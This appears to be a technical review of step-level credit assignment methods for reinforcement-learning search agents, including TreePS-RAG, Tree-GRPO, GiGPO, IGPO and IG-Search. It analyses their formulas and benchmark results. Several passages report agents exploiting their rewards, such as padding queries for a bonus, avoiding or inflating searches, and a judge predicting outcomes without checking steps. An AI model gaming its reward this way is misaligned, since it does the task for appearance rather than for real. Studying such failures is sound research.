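Most of these judges need step labels from a stronger model. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, September 2026) showed that a judge can learn to locate faulty steps without these labels. Its method, TIPS, is unrelated to the retrieval method of the same name. The judge reads a finished solution, reasons about it in writing, marks each step as valid or not, and gives a verdict on the whole. It receives a reward of 1 if the verdict is right and 0 otherwise. GRPO reinforces everything the judge wrote, including its step checks, so the judge is trained to check steps carefully whenever doing so leads to better verdicts.

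In mathematics this works very well. After training on 3,200 solutions labelled only as right or wrong, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model improved from 60.3 to 85.2 F1 on ProcessBench, a test of finding the first wrong step. A 72-billion-parameter judge trained with step labels scored 78.3. Training helped much less without written reasoning. Fan and colleagues found that another Qwen3 model gained 13.9 points when it reasoned before giving the labels, but only 0.7 when it output the labels alone.

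The gains were smaller on trajectories from agents that use tools. The same 4-billion-parameter model improved from 43.7% to 49.1% at finding the first error. On the HotpotQA part of that test, it rose only from 60.4% to 61.2%, and an 8-billion-parameter model fell from 56.8% to 53.6%.

Fan and colleagues explain the difference with a lower bound on how much the judge's reasoning $Z$ must reveal about the true step labels $Y$:

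$$I(Z;Y\mid R) \;\ge\; H(D\mid R) - H_b(P_e) - H(D\mid Y,R).$$

Here $D$ is the true outcome, $R$ is the information the model has before reasoning, and $P_e$ is the error rate of its verdicts. The terms on the right measure, in bits, the uncertainty about the outcome before reasoning, the uncertainty from wrong verdicts, and the uncertainty about the outcome once the step labels are known. Suppose that success and failure seem equally likely before reasoning (1 bit) and the judge's verdicts are wrong 10% of the time (0.47 bits). In mathematics, valid steps almost guarantee a right answer, so the last term is near 0 and the reasoning must carry at least 0.53 bits about the steps. If a retrieval agent's answer still has a 20% chance of going against what its steps suggest, the last term is 0.72 bits and the bound is negative, so it doesn't guarantee that the reasoning carries any information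 about the steps.

Outcomes are a weaker guide to the quality of individual steps in retrieval, because a model can get lucky and answer correctly from memory, or search sensibly and find nothing. The starting model also matters. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which many of the retrieval studies use, verdicts on mathematics problems kept improving, while step labels improved at first and then got worse. Fan and colleagues suggest that this model learned to predict the outcome without checking each step.

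## TreePS-RAG and step values from the agent's own branches

Training on outcomes alone did little to help a judge find the faulty step in a search trajectory. Outcomes are more informative about single steps when the agent continues several times from the same point. TreePS-RAG, by Tianhua Zhang and colleagues, sets the value of a step to the share of its continuations that end in the reference answer, so it needs no teacher, judge or step annotations. ReasonRAG also scored steps with trees, but GPT-4o wrote those steps before training began, whereas in TreePS-RAG the current agent generates new trees throughout training.

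### Growing a tree on a fixed budget

If every step branched eight ways, a tree would have 4,096 leaves after four steps. TreePS-RAG instead has the agent write about eight steps at each depth, as eight independent rollouts would. If $N$ is this budget and $m_{d-1}$ searches are still open at the previous depth, each of them gets

$$B_d = \left\lceil \frac{N}{m_{d-1}} \right\rceil$$

continuations. With $N = 8$, the agent first writes eight opening steps. Any that give an answer become leaves. The program keeps two of the searches, discards the rest, and gives each of the two four continuations. It then keeps up to two searches under each parent, so the next depth can have four open searches with two continuations each, and the last depth eight with one each. A full tree has 32 steps, as many as eight rollouts of four steps.

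The choice of searches depends on what they retrieved. For two searches that returned the sets of passages $P_i$ and $P_j$, the program computes their Jaccard similarity,

$$J(i,j) = \frac{|P_i \cap P_j|}{|P_i \cup P_j|}.$$

If two searches return three passages each and share two of them, they have two of four distinct passages in common, a similarity of 0.5. The program groups sibling searches into two clusters by how similar their results are and keeps one search from each. On the fragrance question, five wordings of "who is the singer behind Curious?" might return the same three passages, and continuing all five would mostly produce the same trajectories.

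Finally, the program randomly draws eight root-to-leaf paths for training. Unless the agent answered immediately, these paths begin with only two different searches, whereas eight independent rollouts can begin with eight different ones.

### From leaves to advantages

Each leaf has an exact-match reward of 0 or 1. The value $V(n)$ of step $n$ is the Monte Carlo estimate described earlier, here the average reward over the set $L(n)$ of leaves below the step. The advantage compares this value with the value of the whole tree and with the value of the step before it, $p(n)$:

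$$A(n) = \frac{\big(V(n) - V(\text{root})\big) + \big(V(n) - V(p(n))\big)}{\sqrt{|L(n)|}}.$$

Suppose the agent's tree for the fragrance question has eight leaves, three of them correct, so the root has a value of 0.375. One opening search returns the passage that names Spears. The other, for the birthplace of "the singer behind Curious", returns nothing useful. After the first search, the agent tries two follow-ups, one for Spears's birthplace and one for a general biography.

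| Step | Correct leaves | Value | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for the singer | 3 of 4 | 0.75 | +0.375 |
| Then search for the birthplace | 2 of 2 | 1.00 | +0.62 |
| Then search for a biography | 1 of 2 | 0.50 | −0.09 |
| Correct answer after the biography | 1 of 1 | 1.00 | +1.125 |
| Wrong answer after the biography | 0 of 1 | 0.00 | −0.875 |
| Search for "the singer behind Curious" | 0 of 4 | 0.00 | −0.375 |

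The biography search has a higher value than the tree as a whole but a lower value than the step before it, so its advantage is slightly negative. Training therefore discourages this search even though one path through it reached the right answer. Plain GRPO cannot discourage a single step in a successful rollout, because it gives every token in a rollout the same advantage. With three successes in eight rollouts, that would be +1.21 for each token of a successful rollout and −0.72 for each token of a failed one. TreePS-RAG also gives the search for the singer +0.375 in the path that ends with a wrong answer, where GRPO would penalise it.

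The formula uses a square root because an early step appears in several training trajectories, and each appearance adds to the update. With four leaves, a step can appear four times, but the formula only halves its advantage, so an opening search can still have twice the total effect of a final answer with the same differences in value.

A useless step can still get credit when it lies on a good path. If the agent repeats the search for the singer and the value stays at 0.75, the comparison with the previous step gives 0, but the comparison with the root gives +0.375 before scaling, so the formula reinforces the repetition. If all eight leaves are wrong, every value and every advantage is 0, as in GRPO.

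### Gains with and without matched training

Zhang and colleagues trained TreePS-RAG and Search-R1 on the same 12,000 questions from HotpotQA and Natural Questions, with the same rollout budget and settings. Across seven datasets, Search-R1 with GRPO averages 47.7 EM when it starts from Qwen3-4B and 47.0 when it starts from Qwen3-8B. TreePS-RAG averages 49.1 and 48.7, gains of 1.4 and 1.7 points.

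With Qwen2.5-7B, TreePS-RAG scores 49.0 against 39.6 for Search-R1, a gain of 9.4 points, but the Search-R1 scores are the published ones. Search-R1 trained on 170,000 questions with five rollouts per question instead of eight, and its loop stopped after four actions. TreePS-RAG made ten passes over its 12,000 questions and could take up to 64 actions in testing. Given these differences, the step advantages may account for only a small part of the gain.

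The matched gains are more credible but small, about as large as the difference between the two Search-R1 averages that Xiao and colleagues report. Still, TreePS-RAG beats Search-R1 on six datasets with both models and ties on Bamboogle. It gains about 2 points on the single-hop sets and only about 1 on the multi-hop sets, even though step credit should matter most on the multi-hop sets. Training may have improved something simpler than how the agent chains searches, such as how it decides when to stop and answer.

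### Taking the method apart

Zhang and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B on trees without the step advantage, giving each path an ordinary GRPO advantage. In another version, they chose which searches to keep at random instead of based on their passages. Scores on the small Bamboogle set varied a lot between versions, so the last column excludes it.

| Qwen3-4B | Mean EM, seven sets | Mean EM without Bamboogle |
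|---|---|---|
| Search-R1, GRPO | 47.7 | 46.7 |
| TreePS-RAG | 49.1 | 48.3 |
| Tree without step advantage | 46.7 | 46.7 |
| Tree without step advantage, random pruning | 45.8 | 45.7 |

The tree by itself does not improve on independent rollouts. Pruning by passages adds about a point and makes up for the loss of variety among trajectories, and the step advantage adds another 1.6 to 2.3 points. Zhang and colleagues attribute this last gain "directly and unambiguously" to the step advantage, but switching back to GRPO also restores the division by the standard deviation, which gives more weight to questions that nearly always succeed or nearly always fail. A run with both step values and that division would separate the two changes.

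A larger tree raised the mean score only slightly, from 49.06 to 49.50. With fixed branching of nine, seven, five and one, and three searches kept under each parent, it can have 102 steps instead of 32. Most of the gain was on HotpotQA and Natural Questions, the two datasets in the training mix, while the score on 2WikiMultihopQA fell by a point. Both versions trained on eight paths per question, so the extra leaves could help only by making the step values more accurate.

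In another test, Zhang and colleagues removed the wrong answer from each model's failed runs and let the other model continue. On every dataset, TreePS-RAG corrected more of Search-R1's runs than Search-R1 did of TreePS-RAG's. One question was whether *Splash* or *Christopher Robin* had more writers. Search-R1 had found the two writers of *Splash* but only composers and musicians for *Christopher Robin*, and it answered anyway. When TreePS-RAG took over, it searched again and found three writers for that film.

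This asymmetry is weaker evidence than it looks. TreePS-RAG answers more questions correctly, so the questions it fails on are probably harder on average, and Search-R1 had to continue the failed runs on those questions. Two models equally good at continuing runs would then still show a gap. Letting each model also retry its own failed runs would have provided a baseline.

### Tree-GRPO and branches at random points

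Tree-GRPO (Ji, Ma and colleagues, 2025, *Tree Search for LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning*) first completes $M$ independent rollouts, then picks $K$ random points in each and has the agent continue from every point to a new answer. This gives $M(K+1)$ rollouts. A random point is halfway through a rollout on average, so a continuation takes about half the compute of a full rollout, and the total is equivalent to about $M(1 + K/2)$ full rollouts. With two initial rollouts and two points in each, the agent gets six rollouts for about the compute of four.

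Tree-GRPO adds two GRPO advantages for each rollout, one that compares it with the others in its tree and one that compares it with all rollouts on the question. It does not calculate a value for each step. Step credit comes from the text that rollouts share. If two rollouts begin with the same search and only one succeeds, their advantages within the tree are +0.71 and −0.71. These roughly cancel on the shared search, so the within-tree comparison mainly changes what the agent does after the branch.

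Ji and colleagues show that when one continuation wins and one loses, comparing them within the tree gives an update in the same direction as the DPO update on that pair. The update's weight is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the winning continuation, so it is largest when the result is most uncertain. Tree-GRPO therefore learns from the same kind of comparison as ReasonRAG, but it compares continuations that the current agent wrote.

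The benefit is largest when the rollout budget is small. The table gives mean EM on the four multi-hop datasets for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, using the best tree shape Ji and colleagues list for each budget.

| Budget per question, in full rollouts | GRPO | Tree-GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14.9 | 31.6 |
| 4 | 31.8 | 36.8 |
| 8 | 31.4 | 36.4 |
| 16 | 33.9 | 37.3 |

With a budget of four, Tree-GRPO outperforms GRPO with sixteen, partly because it has more rollouts. When Ji and colleagues kept the tree but compared each rollout with all the others on the question instead of within its tree, the score was 33.8. The extra rollouts therefore account for 2 of the 5 points gained at a budget of four, and the comparison within trees accounts for the other 3. About half of those 3 points come from eight Bamboogle questions.

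Comparing rollouts only within the same tree made training collapse at this budget, because each tree had just three rollouts. With seven per tree, the same method scored 34.6. Where branches start also matters. When Ji and colleagues let branches start in the middle of a step instead of between steps, the score fell to 22.2, far below plain GRPO.

For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, Tree-GRPO's multi-hop gain over GRPO is only 1.4 points (37.8 against 36.4). This GRPO baseline also scores higher than the one behind TreePS-RAG's nine-point lead. Ji and colleagues trained separate agents for single-hop and multi-hop questions, and the GRPO versions average 42.4 over all seven datasets, 2.8 points above the published Search-R1 scores that TreePS-RAG used.

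### GiGPO and states that happen to recur

Separate rollouts sometimes reach the same state without planned branching. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025) introduces GiGPO, which finds these cases after the rollouts are complete. It groups the actions the agent took from the same state and compares what followed. Suppose two rollouts retrieve the passage about Spears, and then one searches for Spears's birthplace and succeeds while the other searches for albums and fails. GiGPO credits the birthplace search and penalises the album search.

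If the final reward is $r$ and a rollout has $T$ steps, an action at step $t$ has the return $R_t = \gamma^{T-t} r$, where a discount $\gamma$ below 1 favours actions that soon lead to an answer. The step advantage $A^S$ normalises this return within the group of actions from the same state, and GiGPO adds it to the ordinary GRPO advantage $A^E$:

$$A = A^E + \omega A^S,$$

with $\omega = 1$ in all their experiments. For search, two states count as the same if their text similarity exceeds 0.9. The grouping requires no extra rollouts. In a household task, the additional calculations took about half a second of a six-minute training iteration.

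GiGPO does not fix the problem with the five rollouts on the fragrance question. All five start from the same question, so their first queries form one group, and comparing them mostly repeats the comparison of final answers. The failed rollout that found Spears gets −0.45 from GRPO and another −0.45 from the step advantage, so GiGPO penalises its good first query twice. The step advantage adds new information only at later states that several rollouts share, because a step from any other later state has nothing to be compared with.

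Such states are common in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores in which the agent moves among a limited set of rooms and objects. More than 65% of ALFWorld states recurred, and GiGPO raised the success rate of a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 72.8% to about 86%. A retrieval agent can word its queries in many ways, so its rollouts diverge sooner. Feng and colleagues suggest that GiGPO still helps by discouraging an agent from repeating a query within one rollout. Their 7-billion-parameter agent used only about 1.6 searches per multi-hop question.

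GiGPO's published search results average 47.2 for the 7-billion-parameter model and 42.1 for the 3-billion-parameter one. These averages include Bamboogle scores of 68.9 and 64.1, more than 25 points above any other score in the same comparison. Zhang and colleagues found that the evaluation apparently did not divide by the 125 questions in the set. When they repeated the experiments, they got Bamboogle scores of 40.8 and 30.4. These scores lower the averages to 43.2 and 37.3 and roughly halve GiGPO's lead over Search-R1, to just under 5 points for both models.

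Even that lead disappeared in matched runs, where GiGPO averaged 43.8 with Qwen3-4B and 43.1 with Qwen3-8B, about 4 points below Search-R1 with GRPO. A competing team ran this test and may not have found the best settings for GiGPO. Still, the result fits the expectation that comparing recurring states works better in a household simulation than in open-ended search.

### TriGRPO and branches that reuse a success

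TriGRPO, described in *Hindsight Credit Assignment over Trees for Agentic RL* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), uses what the agent has just found to work, which random branches and chance repeats do not. It stores the successful rollouts on the current question. When another rollout reaches a state that a successful one passed through, the program can start a branch there with the successful rollout's action, and the agent continues from it without further help.

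They prove that this helps on average. Let $q(a)$ be the chance of success after action $a$, and $h$ the agent's overall chance of success from the state. If the replacement comes at random from the actions in successful rollouts, it raises the expected chance of success by

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}[q(a)]}{h},$$

where the variance is over the agent's own choice of actions. Suppose the agent chooses equally often between a query that leads to success 60% of the time and one that does so 10% of the time. Its overall chance is 35%. Six out of seven successes come from the better query, so copying a query from a successful rollout raises the chance to about 53%. The guarantee does not quite cover TriGRPO itself, whose code prefers the stored action with the fewest steps left before success. In search, that may favour rollouts that got lucky with an early guess.

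Training compares an ordinary rollout's reward with those of the other rollouts on the same question, as in GRPO, and with a running average of past rewards on that question and other questions of the same type. A branch that contains a borrowed action is compared only with the rollout it came from, and its advantage applies to the text the agent wrote after that action. The agent learns the borrowed action itself by imitation.

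The running average gives the agent a signal even when every rollout fails. If the past success rate is 30%, all the failures get negative advantages instead of 0, but this does not show which step went wrong. The search experiments ran 663 updates with 256 questions each, about one pass over the 170,000 training questions. Most questions have no history of their own, so the comparison uses the average for their type.

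In search, two states match if they have the same question and all the same earlier queries. After the first step, two rollouts can match only if they began with the same query, so many borrowed actions are probably opening queries.

With the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, TriGRPO averages 38.3 EM on the multi-hop datasets and 52.1 on the single-hop ones, compared with 36.8 and 50.0 listed for Tree-GRPO. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, TriGRPO's multi-hop lead is larger, at 26.6 to 19.1. Zhao and colleagues state that they trained all baselines under identical conditions, but the 3-billion-parameter search scores for GRPO, Tree-GRPO and GiGPO match the published ones almost exactly, including GiGPO's faulty 64.1 on Bamboogle. The training data and search limits therefore probably differed. TreePS-RAG's published averages for the 3-billion-parameter model are slightly higher than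 TriGRPO's, at 39.3 and 52.4, but that comparison is unmatched too.

The controlled evidence for hindsight comes from ALFWorld, where Zhao and colleagues removed parts of the method from a 3-billion-parameter agent.

| Version | Success rate on ALFWorld |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 72.9% |
| TriGRPO without past rewards | 81.9% |
| TriGRPO with GiGPO's grouping in place of hindsight branches | 89.5% |
| TriGRPO without credit for branches | 89.8% |
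| TriGRPO | 93.8% |

Past rewards matter most. Credit for hindsight branches adds 4 points, or about five of the 128 test tasks. The full method helped particularly where success was rare. On 40 tasks that the starting model had failed in all 64 attempts, TriGRPO succeeded 70.6% of the time, compared with 38.1% for GRPO.

An experiment by Zhao and colleagues on household chores goes against the idea behind TreePS-RAG. When they also credited each shared early step with the average result of its continuations, the success rate fell from 93.8% to 88.3%. Shuffling these averages among the steps gave 87.5%, one task fewer, so the correct values were hardly better than random ones. The two results may be compatible, because TreePS-RAG replaces the outcome advantage with step values, whereas this experiment added them to it, and household chores differ from search. Nobody has yet repeated the shuffling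 test on a retrieval agent to see whether TreePS-RAG's values work better than shuffled ones.

### The cost and noise of branching

Branching saves computation when continuations share a long beginning. Three rollouts that share their first half take as much computation as two full rollouts, because the agent writes the shared half only once. A retrieval agent is also easy to return to an earlier point, since the program only has to give the model the earlier text. An agent that buys things or edits files would need an environment that can be reset, a requirement that Zhao and colleagues list as a limitation of their method.

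The savings can disappear on easy questions. Suppose seven of the eight steps at the second depth of a TreePS-RAG tree are answers and one is another search. The budget rule then gives that search eight continuations. If they are all answers, the tree has 24 steps, while eight independent rollouts, seven with two steps and one with three, would have 17. Training on eight H20 GPUs took about 68 hours. The program also has to wait for sibling searches to return before it can prune them. Tree-GRPO similarly has to finish one round of branching before starting the next, so Ji and colleagues mostly used a single round.

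The values are noisy because they rest on few leaves. If the agent has a 50% chance of success from some step, the standard error of its value is 0.35 with two leaves and 0.25 with four. In the fragrance example, the biography search got a negative advantage because one of its two leaves failed. But even if the agent succeeds 75% of the time after a search, at least one of two attempts will fail 44% of the time. Leaves that share a later step also tend to succeed or fail together, so four leaves can contain little more information than two.

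More leaves would reduce this noise, but they would not correct a biased sample. In the easy-question example, suppose the seven early answers are right and the eight later ones are wrong. The opening search that led to the extra search has three correct leaves out of eleven, so its value is 0.27, although three of its four continuations succeeded. TreePS-RAG averages over leaves, so one long branch can outweigh several short ones. Setting each step's value to the average value of its continuations would avoid this.

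Pruning for variety can also bias the values. Suppose seven of eight opening queries find the right passage and give a 60% chance of success, while the eighth finds something irrelevant and always fails. The agent succeeds on 52.5% of its attempts, but if pruning keeps one query of each kind, the expected value of the tree is only 30%. Such biases may help explain why tripling the size of the tree gained so little. Correct guesses from memory also count as successes in these values, and the same kind of false positive weakened RAG-Gym's rollout labels.

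A similar problem arises when the program decides where to branch based on what the agent wrote. AT²PO, another tree method for search agents, branches at steps whose text the model itself found improbable. *SIPO* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that the original step is then unusual, while the new alternatives are ordinary samples. If improbable steps tend to do worse, the original looks worse than its siblings simply because of how the program selected it. In the paper's model, the expected gap is the selected step's typical improbability score, in standard deviations, times the change in reward per standard deviation. The highest of ten scores is about 1.54 standard deviations above average. If each standard deviation goes with a reward lower by 0.2, the original step's value will be about 0.31 too low.

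SIPO estimates this relationship from the previous batch and corrects for it. It also samples more new alternatives at fewer points. Tree-GRPO largely avoids the selection problem because it picks its branching points at random. With Qwen3-8B, SIPO beats AT²PO by 1.31 points on multi-hop questions and 1.07 on single-hop ones. Fu and colleagues report the checkpoint with the best average on the evaluation questions, which somewhat inflates the scores of any method evaluated this way.

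## IGPO, IG-Search and the likelihood of the correct answer as a step score

TreePS-RAG needs several complete continuations to estimate how good a search was. An estimate that takes less compute is to append the reference answer to the trajectory after the search and calculate the probability the model assigns to it. The search gets credit if it made the answer more likely. The change in likelihood is the answer-likelihood gain, which the papers call information gain.

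Branches show how often the agent succeeds if it keeps searching, whereas the likelihood reflects how well it would do if it had to answer immediately. The two estimates can differ a lot early in a multi-hop search, when the agent may be on the right track but unable to answer yet.

### How IGPO turns likelihood into a reward

Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Information Gain-based Policy Optimization*, added this score to GRPO and called the result IGPO. Let $a_1, \dots, a_L$ be the tokens of the reference answer, and $h_t$ the question with everything up to and including search $t$. The answer's average log-probability and the reward for the search are

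$$\ell_t = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L}\log \pi_\theta(a_j \mid h_t, a_{<j}), \qquad r_t = \ell_t - \ell_{t-1}.$$

Suppose that on the fragrance question, the average log-probability per token of "McComb, Mississippi" is −3.0 before any search, −2.4 after the passage naming Spears, and −0.4 after the passage with the birthplace. The two searches then score 0.6 and 2.0. The corresponding probability per token rises from 5% to 9% and then to 67%.

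The final turn earns the answer's F1, or a penalty if the format is wrong. Likelihood gains and F1 have different scales, so Wang and colleagues normalise each separately over all rollouts on the same question, as GRPO does with final rewards. If $\tilde r_k$ is the normalised reward of turn $k$, every token the agent wrote in turn $t$ gets

$$\tilde R_t = \sum_{k=t}^{T}\gamma^{\,k-t}\,\tilde r_k$$

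in place of GRPO's advantage. They set $\gamma = 1$, so a search gets full credit for later gains and for the final answer.

The raw gains add up to the total rise in likelihood, however many searches the agent makes, but the normalised gains do not, because normalisation subtracts the group's mean gain from each one. With a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.6, a search that leaves the likelihood unchanged adds −0.5 to its own total and to that of every earlier turn. If searches on a question mostly mislead the model and the mean gain is negative, such a search adds a positive amount, so the agent can increase its reward by searching more.

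Like outcome reward, IGPO needs the reference answer, but it doesn't need a teacher, judge or extra search. It appends one copy of the answer for each turn and restricts each copy to the text up to that turn, so one forward pass scores them all. This adds less than 0.02% to the time of a training step.

### What IGPO gains

Wang and colleagues trained instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models with each kind of reward separately and with both together. The agents searched the web through Google, with 16 rollouts per question and up to ten turns. The table gives mean F1 over seven datasets.

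| Reward | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer only (GRPO) | 32.3 | 51.9 |
| Likelihood gain only | 34.6 | 53.5 |
| Both | 48.9 | 60.2 |

The likelihood gain works slightly better than the final answer when each is used alone as a reward. This is less surprising given that the gains over a whole rollout add up to how much likelier the reference answer became, which is a kind of outcome reward. Because this reward is graded, rollouts can receive different rewards even when all their answers are wrong.

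The 16.6-point gain for the smaller model may partly reflect a weak baseline. Xie, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *TIPS*, got a mean F1 of 38.6 from GRPO with the same starting model, although their agent could search only a copy of Wikipedia, at most four times. The 7-billion-parameter comparison looks more reliable because PPO and two other outcome-trained baselines scored between 49.7 and 52.0.

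Google search also contributes a lot to the headline score of 60.2. With local retrieval, the 7-billion-parameter IGPO agent has a mean F1 of 45.7, according to *BiCAA* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which took the result from IGPO's code repository. Wang and colleagues also compare IGPO with published scores for Search-R1, StepSearch and GiGPO, but those scores come from other training and retrieval settings, so the comparison with GRPO is better evidence.

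### Random documents as the baseline

The likelihood can change during a turn for reasons other than the search results, because the agent also writes down its reasoning and a query. Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *IG-Search*, therefore replaced the previous turn with a different baseline. They keep the agent's reasoning and query but swap the retrieved documents for documents from searches on other questions. If $C_t$ is the real context after search $t$ and $C_t^{(1)}, \dots, C_t^{(N)}$ are versions with random documents, the score is

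$$g_t = \ell(C_t) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\ell\big(C_t^{(j)}\big),$$

where $\ell$ is the same average log-probability and $N = 3$. The agent also summarises the evidence after each search, and the program swaps this summary along with the documents.

Their two-hop example asks for the father of the father of modern experimental psychology. The reference answer is Maximilian Wundt.

| Query | Real documents | Random documents | Score |
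|---|---|---|---|
| "father of modern experimental psychology" | −2.07 | −3.59 | 1.52 |
| "Wilhelm Wundt father" | −0.41 | −1.15 | 0.74 |

IGPO's formula would give the second search $-0.41 + 2.07 = 1.66$, more than twice as much. The scores differ because the likelihood rises from −2.07 to −1.15 even when the second search returns random documents. The agent had just written that it needed to find Wilhelm Wundt's father, which probably steered the model towards a name it had already read. IGPO includes this rise in the search turn's score, while IG-Search excludes it from the query's score.

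The example is easier than a typical two-hop question because the first passage already names Maximilian Wundt as a parent. The second search only confirms the answer, but its score is still about half that of the first search.

### Keeping the agent from avoiding searches

IG-Search adds the score only to the query's tokens. If $\hat A$ is the rollout's GRPO advantage and the query has $n$ tokens, each token gets $\hat A + 0.3\,g_t/n$. In the Wundt example, the two queries receive total bonuses of 0.46 and 0.22. Without the division by $n$, the agent learned to write needlessly long queries that collected a larger bonus, and mean EM fell from 43.0 to 40.8.

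Before using a score, the program sets it to 0 if it is within 0.5 of zero, multiplies negative scores by 0.1, and compresses scores above 3. The treatment of negative scores matters most. About 27% of searches score below −0.5, meaning that the real documents were clearly less helpful than random ones. At full strength, these penalties taught the agent to avoid searching. It dropped to about one search per question, compared with 1.85 under the default settings, and its mean EM was 39.1, below the 40.3 it reached with no step reward.

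With all the corrections and the 3-billion-parameter base model, IG-Search scores 43.0, which is 2.5 points above the 40.5 of AutoRefine, the outcome-trained agent it builds on. Both scores are averages over three seeds, with standard deviations of 0.5 and 0.8, so the gain is unlikely to be noise. The gain is 3.5 points at 1.5 billion parameters, 2.1 at 7 billion and 2.3 at 14 billion. The likelihood calculations add 15 seconds to a training step of 236 seconds, or 6.4%.

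The 3-billion-parameter base model also beats StepSearch on three of the four multi-hop benchmarks and nearly ties it on MuSiQue, without sub-questions from GPT-4o. Liang and colleagues take this as evidence that the model's own confidence can replace such annotations. But even without the step reward, their agent beat StepSearch on the same three benchmarks, so most of the advantage comes from AutoRefine.

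The choice of baseline also matters. Removing the documents gave 40.3, no better than having no step reward, and using the lowest-ranked results for the same query gave 41.4. Liang and colleagues did not test IGPO's previous-turn baseline in the same setup. Their 3-billion-parameter agent has a higher mean F1 than IGPO's (51.8 against 48.9), but the two also differ in training data, search engine and the summarising step.

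### A necessary search that reveals nothing yet

One of Wang and colleagues' examples asks for the birthday of the mother of Augusta Marie of Holstein-Gottorp. The agent searched for Augusta Marie, then her parents, then her mother's birth date, and answered correctly. IGPO scored the three searches −0.39, 0.45 and 0.78. Wang and colleagues describe the first search as a failure that IGPO rightly penalised. But it was a sensible start, and it may have lowered the likelihood of the correct answer only because the passage gave Augusta Marie's own birthday.

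IGPO reduces the penalty on an early search by adding later gains to its reward. With the mean of 0.3 and standard deviation of 0.6 used above, the three normalised rewards are −1.15, 0.25 and 0.80. The first search gets their sum, −0.10, the second gets 1.05, and both also get credit for the correct answer. But if the agent finds the passage about Spears and then searches for albums, there is no later gain to add, so IGPO gives the good first search little credit. A branch estimate would credit it, because other continuations from the same passage succeed.

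IG-Search does not credit earlier searches for gains from later ones. If the model cannot guess the birthplace from Spears's name, the first search scores about 0 and receives only the ordinary advantage from the final answer.

This may not happen often on the standard benchmarks. On multi-hop questions, the trained IG-Search agent's first search scores 0.91 on average, its second 0.68 and its third 0.31. The first passages retrieved often seem to mention the answer, as in the Wundt example, or narrow down the possibilities. But many necessary searches could still score near 0 despite these averages, and questions with longer chains probably have more of them.

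*A²TGPO* (2026) addresses part of the problem by normalising gains separately for each turn position. A first search is then compared with other first searches on the same question, not with later searches that had more evidence to build on. The method outperformed outcome-trained and step-level baselines with three starting models. It still cannot distinguish a useful first search from a useless one if neither changes the likelihood of the correct answer.

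### Answers that appear without support or are already known

A passage can make the correct answer more likely without supporting it. If the answer is McComb, Mississippi, an article that lists it as the location of a music festival may make the model more likely to write that name, since language models readily copy from their context. Comparing with random documents does not remove this effect, because they do not contain the name. Liang and colleagues measure search quality by whether the documents contain the reference answer, so they would also count such a passage as a success.

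Wang and colleagues tested whether IGPO encourages correct answers with poor support. They took questions that both IGPO and GRPO had answered correctly, removed the final answers, and had Gemini 2.5 Pro infer each answer from the remaining reasoning. With the 7-billion-parameter agents, Gemini inferred the correct answer from 92.0% of IGPO's traces and 89.0% of GRPO's. This is mildly reassuring, but Gemini may already know many of the answers, and it could also pick out the right name from a trace that mentions it without supporting it.

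The opposite error occurs when a question has several valid answers. For "Who is the author of Childhood?", the reference answer is Leo Tolstoy, but the agent found a memoir of that title by Nathalie Sarraute. The search scored −0.81. An outcome reward would also mark the answer wrong, but IGPO penalises the search a second time. Wang and colleagues found this pattern often in the training data and blame the data, not the method. They report that IGPO does worse than GRPO on only 3.6% of test questions. By the same count, IGPO does better on 71% of MuSiQue questions, which is hard to reconcile with a mean F1 only 7.7 points higher.

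If the model already knows the answer, the score is a poor measure of the search. In one of Liang and colleagues' examples, a search for the capital of France scored only 0.13, because the model was already confident in "Paris". A search for the year the Eiffel Tower was completed scored −0.24, although the passage gave the correct year, 1889. The passage also mentioned 1887, when construction began, and this probably made the model less certain. IG-Search sets both scores to 0. IGPO has no such threshold, and when all the gains on a question are tiny, dividing by the standard deviation scales them up to the size of real gains.

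A score near 0 is still better for useless searches than the credit they get from outcome reward, but useful searches on the same questions also go unrewarded.

### Does the appended answer distort the score?

Liu and colleagues, who developed PiCA, object to appending the reference answer in the middle of a trajectory. An agent that has only found Spears's name would normally search again, so the model would never produce the combined text, and the answer's probability may be a biased measure of progress.

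IGPO partly deals with this by formatting the answer like a real final turn. It inserts the thought "Now there's enough information to answer" before the answer, which appears between its usual markers. This avoids an abrupt change of format, but after a first hop the inserted thought is false. Subtracting a baseline should cancel some of the remaining bias, since both contexts end with the same answer, but not any bias that depends on what the search returned.

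No experiment has shown how much this matters. PiCA does better than TIPS, which also uses answer likelihood, but PiCA has a judge trained on labels from larger models and a penalty for long trajectories. Liu and colleagues did not compare PiCA with IGPO. A direct test would compare likelihood gains with the results of letting the agent continue from the same points.

### TIPS and the choice of scoring model

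TIPS uses a frozen copy of the agent to compute the likelihood, and the best results came from refreshing it about every 200 updates. The training algorithm is PPO. If $\Phi(s)$ is the log-probability that the copy writes any accepted answer from state $s$, a search that leads from $s_{t-1}$ to $s_t$ earns

$$\alpha\big[\Phi(s_t) - \Phi(s_{t-1})\big].$$

This is potential-based shaping. Unlike PiCA, TIPS sets the potential at the end of every trajectory to 0. The final turn therefore receives whatever part of the added reward the searches did not, and the added rewards cannot change which policy is best.

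With the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, TIPS raised mean EM from 37.3 to 41.7. The largest gains were on 2Wiki (32.9 to 43.0), HotpotQA (34.5 to 43.0) and MuSiQue (8.9 to 17.1). Part of the improvement comes from stability, since plain PPO got worse during training and only partly recovered. The 3-billion-parameter model improved from 30.2 to 33.6. Scoring adds about 12% to the computation and 16 to 18% to the time for each training step. This is far more than in IGPO, because TIPS runs a separate model.

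Xie and colleagues also tried other scoring models, which is a useful test of whether an external teacher helps.

| Agent | Plain PPO | Own frozen copy | Qwen3-4B trained with TIPS | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.3 | 41.7 | 30.0 | 29.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 45.1 | 48.4 | 45.9 | 43.0 |

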